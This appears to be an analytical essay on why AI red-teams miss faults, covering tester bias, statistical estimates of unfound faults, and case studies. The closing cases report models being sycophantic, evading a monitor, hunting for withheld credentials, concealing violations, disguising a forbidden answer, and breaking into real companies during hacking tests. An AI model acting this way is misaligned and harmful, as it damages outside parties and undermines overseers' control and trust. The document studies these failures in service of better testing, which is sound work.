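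Some interviewees knew they weren't qualified to judge everything. One said that checking instructions for making poison gas needed a professional, and that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists. Yet none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

Many interviewees used automatic classifiers or language models to score the answers, since nobody could read them all. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. A shared scoring tool spreads its builders' assumptions to everyone who uses it. One interviewee acknowledged inheriting a definition of toxicity from an existing classifier. If several teams use the same classifier, they can all overlook the same harmful answers while believing they have checked each other's work.

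### Which findings people believe

Staff who triage a tester's report may decide that it doesn't describe a real fault, and they are often right. An interviewee pointed out that a model may respond to a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions that pose no real danger. Other cases are less clear, such as an attack that works once and then fails, or an answer that begins with a refusal but goes on to give the harmful information. Someone who already believes that the model is safe in the area being tested can attribute the single success to chance, or stop reading after the refusal.

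Two interviewees found it hard to say whether giving a user the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song counts as a copyright violation. One of them removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of tests, because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. He may well have been right, but his tests could no longer reveal faults in a model's answers to those prompts, and a colleague who used his version would have no reason to think about copyright.

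Wason's experiment shows that people can hold on to an idea after learning that it is wrong. When Wason told students that their rule was incorrect, more than half of the next sets they proposed still fitted it. Three students then announced the same rule in different words.

The parallel with triage is loose because the students heard the verdict from the person who had made up the rule, whereas nobody in triage has the right answer. Triage staff can therefore keep a favourite theory more easily, but they also have better reasons for doubt. None of these experiments asked people to judge somebody else's report of a fault, so the evidence about triage is weaker than the evidence about choosing inputs. A company could test this cheaply by sending the same reports to two groups, telling only one that the model had already passed its safety tests, and comparing how many reports each group rejected.

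### Why teams still need a common picture

Shared assumptions are usually an advantage at work. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse argued in 1993 that expert teams coordinate well because their members have similar expectations about the task and about each other. Later research has generally supported this claim. An aircraft crew can't discuss every move in an emergency, so each person has to predict what the others will do.

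The same predictability is a disadvantage when a team is looking for faults that nobody has imagined. If five testers each think of ten attacks, they have 50 between them when no two are alike, but only ten when their lists are identical. The more their lists overlap, the more likely it is that they will all miss the same fault. The engineers at Kulkarni's company who all extracted the same hidden instructions had probably begun with similar ideas about where to look.

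But a red team whose members had nothing in common would do badly too. They would repeat each other's attacks without realising it, record results in ways nobody else could use, and argue about what was serious. Even dividing up the work requires some agreement about what the parts of the system are.

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues distinguished what team members know about their equipment and task from what they know about each other and how they work together. A red team can agree about who tests what and how to log the results without agreeing about how the model works or where it is likely to fail. Testers can keep their ideas about the model separate by working alone at first and comparing notes later. They will duplicate some work, but a team that shares every idea at the start may never find out what its members would have tried on their own.

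The separation can't be complete. A team has to agree, for instance, on what counts as a serious fault, and that shared assumption can itself hide faults. The positive findings about shared mental models come mostly from tasks with a known goal, such as flying a simulated mission, so they don't contradict the experiments on testing. A company can reasonably want its testers to share many assumptions when responding to an emergency and fewer when looking for new kinds of fault.

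### When testers notice a fault and keep quiet

Testers may also see a fault and not report it. They may expect an imminent launch to go ahead whatever they find, or they may not want to embarrass colleagues who have spent a year on the product. To a manager, this looks the same as a blind spot, because in both cases there is no report.

The remedies differ, however. A tester who is afraid to speak may benefit from anonymous reporting, a manager outside the product team or a rule that certain findings automatically delay the launch. None of these helps a tester who doesn't know the fault exists. Testers with different assumptions may spot it, but they too will keep quiet if they face the same pressure. The strangest attacks in Salesforce's hackathon often came from employees who chose to be anonymous, so some people may hold back unusual ideas when their names are attached.

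A gap in testing can also be a deliberate choice. In *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, Martin, Rooksby and colleagues observed testing at a small software company, where deciding what to cover was a practical matter, and concluded that an organisation has to define for itself what counts as rigorous. Training testers to notice their biases would waste time if they already know what they are leaving out and why.

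The interviews with red-teamers show both problems. The interviewees stressed that good red-teaming should cover longer conversations, but most of them still tested single messages. They knew about this gap, since they described it themselves. Some reused familiar datasets to compare their results fairly with published work, and one disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. Academic rewards probably explain part of the gap, so another paper warning about long conversations might change less than a journal or employer that valued such tests.

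Overlooking who might be harmed looks more like a real blind spot. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees often assessed risks to people in general without considering specific groups, such as children or older adults. Two of the four researchers specialise in online safety, particularly for young people, which may be why they noticed. They would presumably have their own blind spots if they had to design the attacks.

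Incentives can also create blind spots. Time pressure discourages people from reporting problems, and the experiments by Salman and colleagues suggest that it also changes which tests they think of. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, the way students tested a hypothesis depended partly on how desirable the possible outcomes were. An engineer who badly wants a product to launch may therefore choose weaker attacks without meaning to hide a fault.

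When users discover a fault after launch, a company can ask its testers privately whether any of them had suspected it. If several had, the company should look at what happens to employees who report bad news. If none had, it probably needs testers with different ideas. Testers who now know about the fault may misremember what they thought before, so it is better to have each of them write down their main worries before the launch, in a form that their manager can't read until afterwards.

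## Calculating how many faults remain unfound

Before ending an exercise, a company can use the faults its testers found to estimate how many they missed. The simplest methods assume that misses are independent, so one tester's failure to find a fault has no bearing on whether the next tester will find it. Testers with a shared mental model tend to miss the same faults, and estimates that ignore this are too low.

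### Why similar testers miss more than expected

Suppose two testers each miss half of a system's faults. If their misses are independent, like two coin tosses, they will both miss 50% × 50% = 25% of the faults. Five such testers would all miss only about 3%.

This calculation goes wrong if some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the faults are easy and a tester misses each one 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and a tester misses each one 90% of the time. Each tester still misses 50% of the faults on average. But two testers working separately will both miss an easy fault 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and a hard fault 81% of the time (90% × 90%). On average, they will both miss 41% of the faults, instead of 25% (50% × 50%).

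The same steps work for any mixture of faults. If testers of a certain kind miss a fault with probability m, two of them will both miss it with probability m². The joint miss rate is therefore the average of m² over all the faults. The variance of a set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average, so:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rates

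In the example, every miss rate is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5. The variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and adding the square of the average, 0.25, gives 0.41.

One tester's failure to find a fault is evidence that the fault is hard to find. When the first tester misses a fault, there is a 90% chance that it is one of the hard ones, so the second tester's chance of missing it rises from 50% to 82%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for programs rather than testers. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random choice from all the programs people might write. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally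 likely to make a program fail, a condition they thought improbable in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, later applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program.

The error can be small when difficulty varies little. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent. The error grows as difficulty varies more and as the number of testers increases. This table continues the example of easy and hard faults, for a system with 100 faults.

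| Similar testers | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | New faults found by the last tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 9 |
| 3 | 13% | 37% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 33% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3% | 30% | 3.3 |

The first two testers find nearly all the easy faults, and each later tester has only a 10% chance of finding each remaining hard fault. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect with a hypothetical population of programs that failed on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. To get a majority vote that failed less than once in a billion inputs, engineers would need five programs if failures were independent, but 17 if they clustered as Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

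The formula also assumes that testers work separately. If they copy each other's ideas, they will miss even more of the same faults. The formula gives an average for testers of a certain kind, so any particular pair may do better or worse.

### Testers with opposite weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the first tester misses a fault with probability a and the second with probability b, they both miss it with probability a × b. Averaged over all the faults, this gives:

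joint miss rate = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one tester tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two testers of the same kind have a = b, so the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Suppose that the second tester has the opposite weaknesses, missing the first tester's easy faults 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. Each tester still misses half of the faults, but the chance that both miss any given fault is only 10% × 90% = 9%. The covariance is −0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Replacing one of two similar testers with an equally good one with opposite weaknesses therefore cuts joint misses from 41% to 9%.

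Mixing methods has some benefit even when the weaknesses are not opposite. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, a × b is never greater than the average of a² and b². A mixed pair therefore never has more joint misses than the average of the two matched pairs. It can still do worse than two copies of the better tester if the other tester is weak enough.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the model on data from an experiment in railway signalling. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. They gave the students two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that real contractors had made. After some exclusions, the data covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

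Some faults were much easier to find by one method than by the other. For example, 15% of the checkers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would leave 24.4% of the faults unfound and two testers 30.6%. One of each would leave 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% that independence predicts. Only one of the programs produced this advantage over independence. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts, though still better than either matched pair.

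Sixteen planted faults and a group of students are a small basis for general conclusions, but a company could copy the method. It could plant known faults in a test version of its product, count how many testers miss each one, and calculate the variance. It should work fault by fault rather than by category. When Littlewood and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the average miss rates for two broad types of fault, they predicted that two checkers would leave 20.7% unfound instead of 24.4%, because the averages hid the differences in difficulty within each type.

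### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

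Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas the paper's statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some shared faults came from the same gap in reasoning. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line. The angle between them is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson identified, about half appeared in two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing had already removed many of the faults unique to one program and left the shared ones.

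Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of building systems from several versions of a program, disputed the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem and tested their programs too little. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults, and pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare.

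In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students' own testing. They also pointed out that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not tested whether the failures were independent. A later experiment led by NASA, in which Kelly took part, did test this, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence.

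The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Knight and Leveson claimed little more than that, and they did not conclude that extra versions were useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models can write them cheaply.

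The experiment is indirect evidence about red-teaming, because it shows that people working separately can make the same mistakes when they write a program, which is a different task from looking for faults. The railway data are closer to that task, and there too, some faults were much harder to find than others.

### Estimating the total from two testers' overlap

Planting faults shows how testers perform on known faults, while capture-recapture uses their real findings. Biologists developed the method to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied the method in 1992 to software inspections, in which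 people read documents or code to look for faults.

With two testers, the formula is:

estimated total = first tester's findings × second tester's findings ÷ findings they share

Suppose two testers each find 50 faults, including 25 that both find. The second tester found half of the first tester's faults, so has probably found about half of all the faults. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100. Together they have found 75, so about 25 remain.

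This estimate is correct if each tester has the same 50% chance of finding every fault. But suppose there are 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and two similar testers each find 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. About 41 of the faults will be found by both testers, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59, so only 2 faults seem to remain, when there are really 41.

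| Pair of testers | Findings shared | Found in total | Estimated total | Seem to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults equally hard | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Same weaknesses | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Opposite weaknesses | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

The formula underestimates how many faults remain for the pair that found the fewest, making it seem almost finished, and overestimates how many remain for the pair that found 91% of them, making it seem to have barely started. A manager who used it to compare teams would therefore pick the wrong one.

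The errors are smaller with the railway miss rates. If a program had 100 faults with the same mix of difficulty, two code checkers would miss about 24, but the formula would estimate about 8. A checker and a tester would miss about 19, and the formula would estimate 25. The mixed pair's estimate is roughly right, and because it is too high, it would lead to too much testing rather than too little.

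How a company organises the exercise also affects the overlap. If testers share their notes, they will report more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low. If one tests text and the other tests images, they may find no faults in common, and the formula requires dividing by zero. Triage staff have to decide whether two jailbreaks that use slightly different stories are one fault or two. If they count 11 of the 41 shared findings as separate faults, the estimated total rises from 61 to 83.

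*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes using such estimates to decide whether to repeat an inspection. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues) reports that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining faults with the actual number. One that did, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995), found that the estimates improved after a correction based on experience.

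Using more testers helps because it shows how often people find each fault. With five similar testers in the example, about 16.4 faults would have exactly one finder and about 4 would have exactly two. Having so many faults with only one finder suggests that the testers missed others. A method from the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many remain by squaring the first number, dividing the result by twice the second, and applying a small correction for the number of testers (here, multiplying by 4/5). This gives about 27 remaining faults, close to the true figure of 30.

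But no method based on overlap can detect faults that the testers have no chance of finding. If the system had another 20 such faults, the counts and estimates in these examples would all stay the same.

### The chance that the next finding is new

A team deciding whether to continue may not need to know the total number of faults. It may be enough to know how likely the next finding is to be new. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives this probability:

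chance that the next finding is new ≈ faults reported exactly once ÷ all reports, including repeats

Suppose a team has 200 reports describing 30 different faults, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new fault is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. This works because a report picked at random from the 200 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its fault would be new only if none of the other reports described it, which is true of 12 of the 200.

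Unlike the two-tester formula, this method works even when some faults are harder to find than others. It assumes that future findings will come from the same process as past ones. It also uses duplicate reports, so a company has to keep recording reports of a jailbreak after the first one.

A low chance of finding a new fault doesn't mean that few faults remain. The five testers in the example would produce 250 reports, of which about 16 would describe a fault that nobody else had found. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore between 6% and 7%, close to the true figure of about 6% for a sixth tester of the same kind. More of the same testing will mostly produce repeats, yet 30 of the 100 faults remain unfound.

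Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the computing power needed to find new bugs grows in automated testing. They ran two popular fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software to make it crash, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated that doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding more bugs in the same time would take exponentially more machines, so each new bug might require twice as many as the last.

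Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical ones with 2.5 million. After Google fixes those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five. Böhme and Falk assume that the machines cooperate perfectly, so the real number would be higher.

The explanation is the same as for the five testers. The bugs that are easy to reach appear early, leaving those that few inputs trigger. Human red-teamers can do better because they can notice that an approach has stopped finding faults and invent another. But if they keep trying variations of the same attack, they will probably find new faults more and more slowly, in much the same way.

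### What a clean result proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that when a team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how rare the harm is. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a 299-prompt test has a 95% chance of catching it. But a model that does so once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. A model with half that harm rate would pass 77% of the time, so a pass does little to show which of the two the company has.

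Greater confidence soon requires a great deal of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the reliability required of software that lives depend on. They also argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level.

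These figures assume that the tests are roughly independent. If a tester sends 500 versions of the same role-play prompt, and the model has learned to recognise the trick, the 500 refusals may provide little more evidence than one would.

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence than a single clean prompt. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a red team breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. One failure by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a one-in-1,000 harm. A team that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models learns nothing about a model's safety from a failure. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make a team's clean result reassuring.

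### When to stop

A team should continue as long as the next hour of testing is likely to prevent more harm than it costs:

new faults expected in the next hour × average harm each would cause if it stayed > cost of the hour

The cost covers the tester's time, the triage that follows and any delay to the release. The harm should exclude cases where the repair wouldn't work or where somebody else would have found the fault in time. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* similarly compares the cost of running a fuzzer and handling its findings with the cost of patching the vulnerabilities it would have prevented. That comparison counts only the company's own costs, so a company that also counts the harm to its users will have reason to test for longer.

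Suppose each tester in the example works 40 hours at $150 an hour, costing $6,000, and each fault left in the product causes $2,000 of harm on average. A fifth tester would find about 3.3 new faults and prevent about $6,600 of harm, which is more than the tester costs. A sixth would prevent about $5,900, slightly less than the cost. The company should therefore stop after five testers of this kind, even though the 30 remaining faults would cause about $59,000 of harm.

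Shared blind spots can make the team stop even earlier, because it mistakes agreement between its testers for evidence that they have found nearly everything. After two testers, a third of the same kind would cost $6,000, find 4.5 faults and prevent $9,000 of harm. But the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of only two remaining faults, which would cause about $4,000 of harm, so the team stops.

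A team can correctly predict its own next findings and still stop testing too soon, because the Good-Turing estimate and a falling rate of discovery describe only what the same kind of testing would find next. A different approach might find other faults. The table compares the two options.

| Testers so far | Next tester | New faults expected | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar | Same kind | 4.5 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
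| 2 similar | Opposite weaknesses | 36.5 | $73,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 similar | Same kind | 3.0 | $5,900 | $6,000 |
| 5 similar | Opposite weaknesses | 26.6 | $53,100 | $6,000 |

After five testers, the rule correctly implies that a sixth tester of the same kind isn't worth hiring. However, a sixth tester with the opposite weaknesses would prevent harm worth nearly nine times their cost. Real testers are unlikely to be exact opposites, but the sixth would only have to find slightly more than three new faults to be worth hiring.

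The average harm is harder to estimate than the number of new faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. If users rarely encounter the hard-to-find faults in an AI product, the average will overstate how much harm is prevented by finding them. But attackers search for faults deliberately, so a fault that ordinary users would almost never trigger can still be dangerous.

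A few very serious faults can also greatly increase the number of testers the rule justifies. If one in 1,000 of the remaining faults would cause $100 million of damage, the average harm per fault rises by $100,000, and the rule would justify 43 testers of the same kind instead of five. A company that leaves out such faults because it can't estimate them precisely is treating their cost as zero.

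It is also better to apply the rule to days or weeks of work than to single hours. A tester may spend a day developing a new attack before it finds anything, and a rule based on the last hour's findings would end the attempt just before it succeeded. When testers stop finding faults, a company can give someone with a different background a few days with the system before ending the search. If that person quickly finds several new faults, the earlier testers had run out of ideas while faults remained.

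## Cases in which a developer's own tests missed a fault

Most faults that testers leave behind never become public. Between April 2025 and September 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged serious faults that had got past testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic explained in some detail how it had happened. Four kinds of cause are worth separating, because each needs a different remedy:

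- an overruled warning, where a tester noticed something wrong and the company went ahead anyway
- too little time, where the same testers would have found the fault by the same methods in a few more days or weeks
- a missing test, where more time would not have helped because none of their methods could reveal the fault
- a shared assumption, where nobody looked because everyone believed there was nothing to find

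A case can have several causes. In particular, a shared assumption may be the reason why nobody wrote the missing test.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some were asking for advice about their health or relationships.

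OpenAI had tested the update with standard sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. In-house experts talked with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of this took, except that its experts spend "significant time" with each new model. It reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so this update may not have had any.

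The test scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI decided to trust the figures over the testers' impressions. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and complaints had shown that this was a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

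The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest error was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its human testers (Willison, 2025). That was the immediate cause, but the testers' warning was weak, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever a model felt slightly off would launch very little.

The warning was so weak partly because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A test could have given managers a number, which they would have found harder to dismiss than the experts' vague impression.

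The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on a test that measures their approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic.

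OpenAI also made the decision expecting the update to be fairly subtle. It had tested the individual changes separately, and each one looked beneficial, but it now thinks they may have caused the problem in combination. Some people at the company could imagine this fault, since they had already been talking about it.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a new model as soon as it passed the tests the company runs during training. Anthropic added a step for Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. The *System Card* (2026) describes how the company kept the model away from in-house coding agents for 24 hours while staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams checked whether it might damage Anthropic's own systems.

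The reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They used software to simulate users and try to provoke bad behaviour, first normally and then while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They also replayed a week of employees' real requests to coding agents and checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities. Security specialists red-teamed the model by trying to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

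The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But the reviewers found that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps in its work. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The model became available to staff on February 24.

Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. The model searched the memory of running programs for login details that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. It put a user's internal code on a public web page. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a few cases it tried to hide what it had done. In one, after getting the exact answer to a problem by a forbidden method, it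 reasoned that its submitted answer should not be suspiciously accurate.

According to the system card, the worst behaviour was found only through monitored use after the review. Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the auditing software had trouble simulating very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them would have taken very many transcripts. Second, only a small group could use the model, so its work was less varied than it would be later. Third, the 24-hour limit encouraged reviewers to concentrate on the most obvious failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version to fix technical problems.

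More time would have helped with the rare behaviours. In internal testing, early versions tried to conceal a violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once in ordinary use, the reviewers would have needed at least 300,000 interactions. Targeted tests might need fewer, because they can provoke a behaviour more often. But extra days of testing would not have helped where the software couldn't imitate a long session on a networked computer. The missing test is therefore the better explanation, though the short deadline contributed.

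A shared blind spot doesn't explain this case well, because the reviewers knew that long sessions mattered. The system card calls them the setting Anthropic was "most concerned about". If there was a misleading assumption, it was probably about how to read the results. Whenever Anthropic tested the model's inclinations separately from its abilities, Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. Those results may well have been correct, but the new model could do more damage on the rare occasions it misbehaved, and employees were giving it harder work with less supervision.

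The review still gave Anthropic more information than it had at the same stage with earlier models. Anthropic meant it only as a rough check for the most acute dangers and plans to repeat it.

### The hacking tests that were open to the internet

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 involved an outside company, Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the exercise was meant to measure what they could do. According to their instructions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no internet access, but the connection was open.

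Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the exercises, in which the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers had chosen a company name they thought was invented and checked it, but it matched a real web domain. When models had trouble with the simulated target or went looking elsewhere, some attacked the real domain.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three previously unnoticed incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face in a separate incident prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and it had found all three incidents by the following day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not detected the intrusions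 themselves.

The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Irregular told the other affected developers in late July, but two of the cases became public through the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported Meta's case in August. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says Google confirmed its own case in September after a Wall Street Journal report.

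| Developer and model | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems in January, after failing to find a way to abort its task |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name in four runs, downloading user data and deleting records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
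| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |
| Google, Gemini | Entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using login details it found in public, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into a company and changed its internal systems |
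| OpenAI, unnamed models | Exploited a basic weakness in a real website and used login details they found |

Testing missed two faults here, and they have different explanations. One was the open connection, and the other was the models' willingness to attack real systems once they were online.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations. Both sides may have believed the environment was closed, or each may have thought the other had closed it. Either explanation is consistent with nobody having checked, which anyone could have done by trying to load an outside website from the test machine before starting. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the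 isolation before every evaluation.

Haste may have contributed, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. But the first known incident was in January and the discovery came in July, so the developers had about six months to notice.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have exposed the attacks. Anthropic's first search found harmful behaviour in six of the 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. That person would have been more likely to notice the open internet connection, because a model can use it without attacking anybody.

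The best evidence of a shared assumption comes from the same months. In early April, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers into similar jobs and paused most new product features. If each engineer spent eight 40-hour weeks on this, which is a guess, the total was 48,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

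Anthropic's July report suggests that a test range full of fictional companies can look harmless because nothing in it is real. This could explain why so many capable people strengthened other systems and left this one alone. But Anthropic wrote that explanation afterwards, without saying what the engineers believed at the time. They may have thought another team was responsible for the evaluations, or they may have had more urgent work.

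In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it believed the models had good reason to think everything was simulated. By September, it had changed its mind and concluded, in an assessment of the first three incidents, that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. The researchers restarted the model from various points in the original run and edited the information it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the signs that the internet was real were unambiguous.

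Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When the company built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. A fault this frequent is easy to find with the right test, so the lack of such a test explains the miss much better than a lack of time. The 82% probably overstates how often the model would take such actions in a fixed exercise, because the auditing software was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The designers also knew by then what they were looking for.

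Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but trained only one of them to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests, although the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people's preference for a model outweighed an ambiguous sign that something was wrong.

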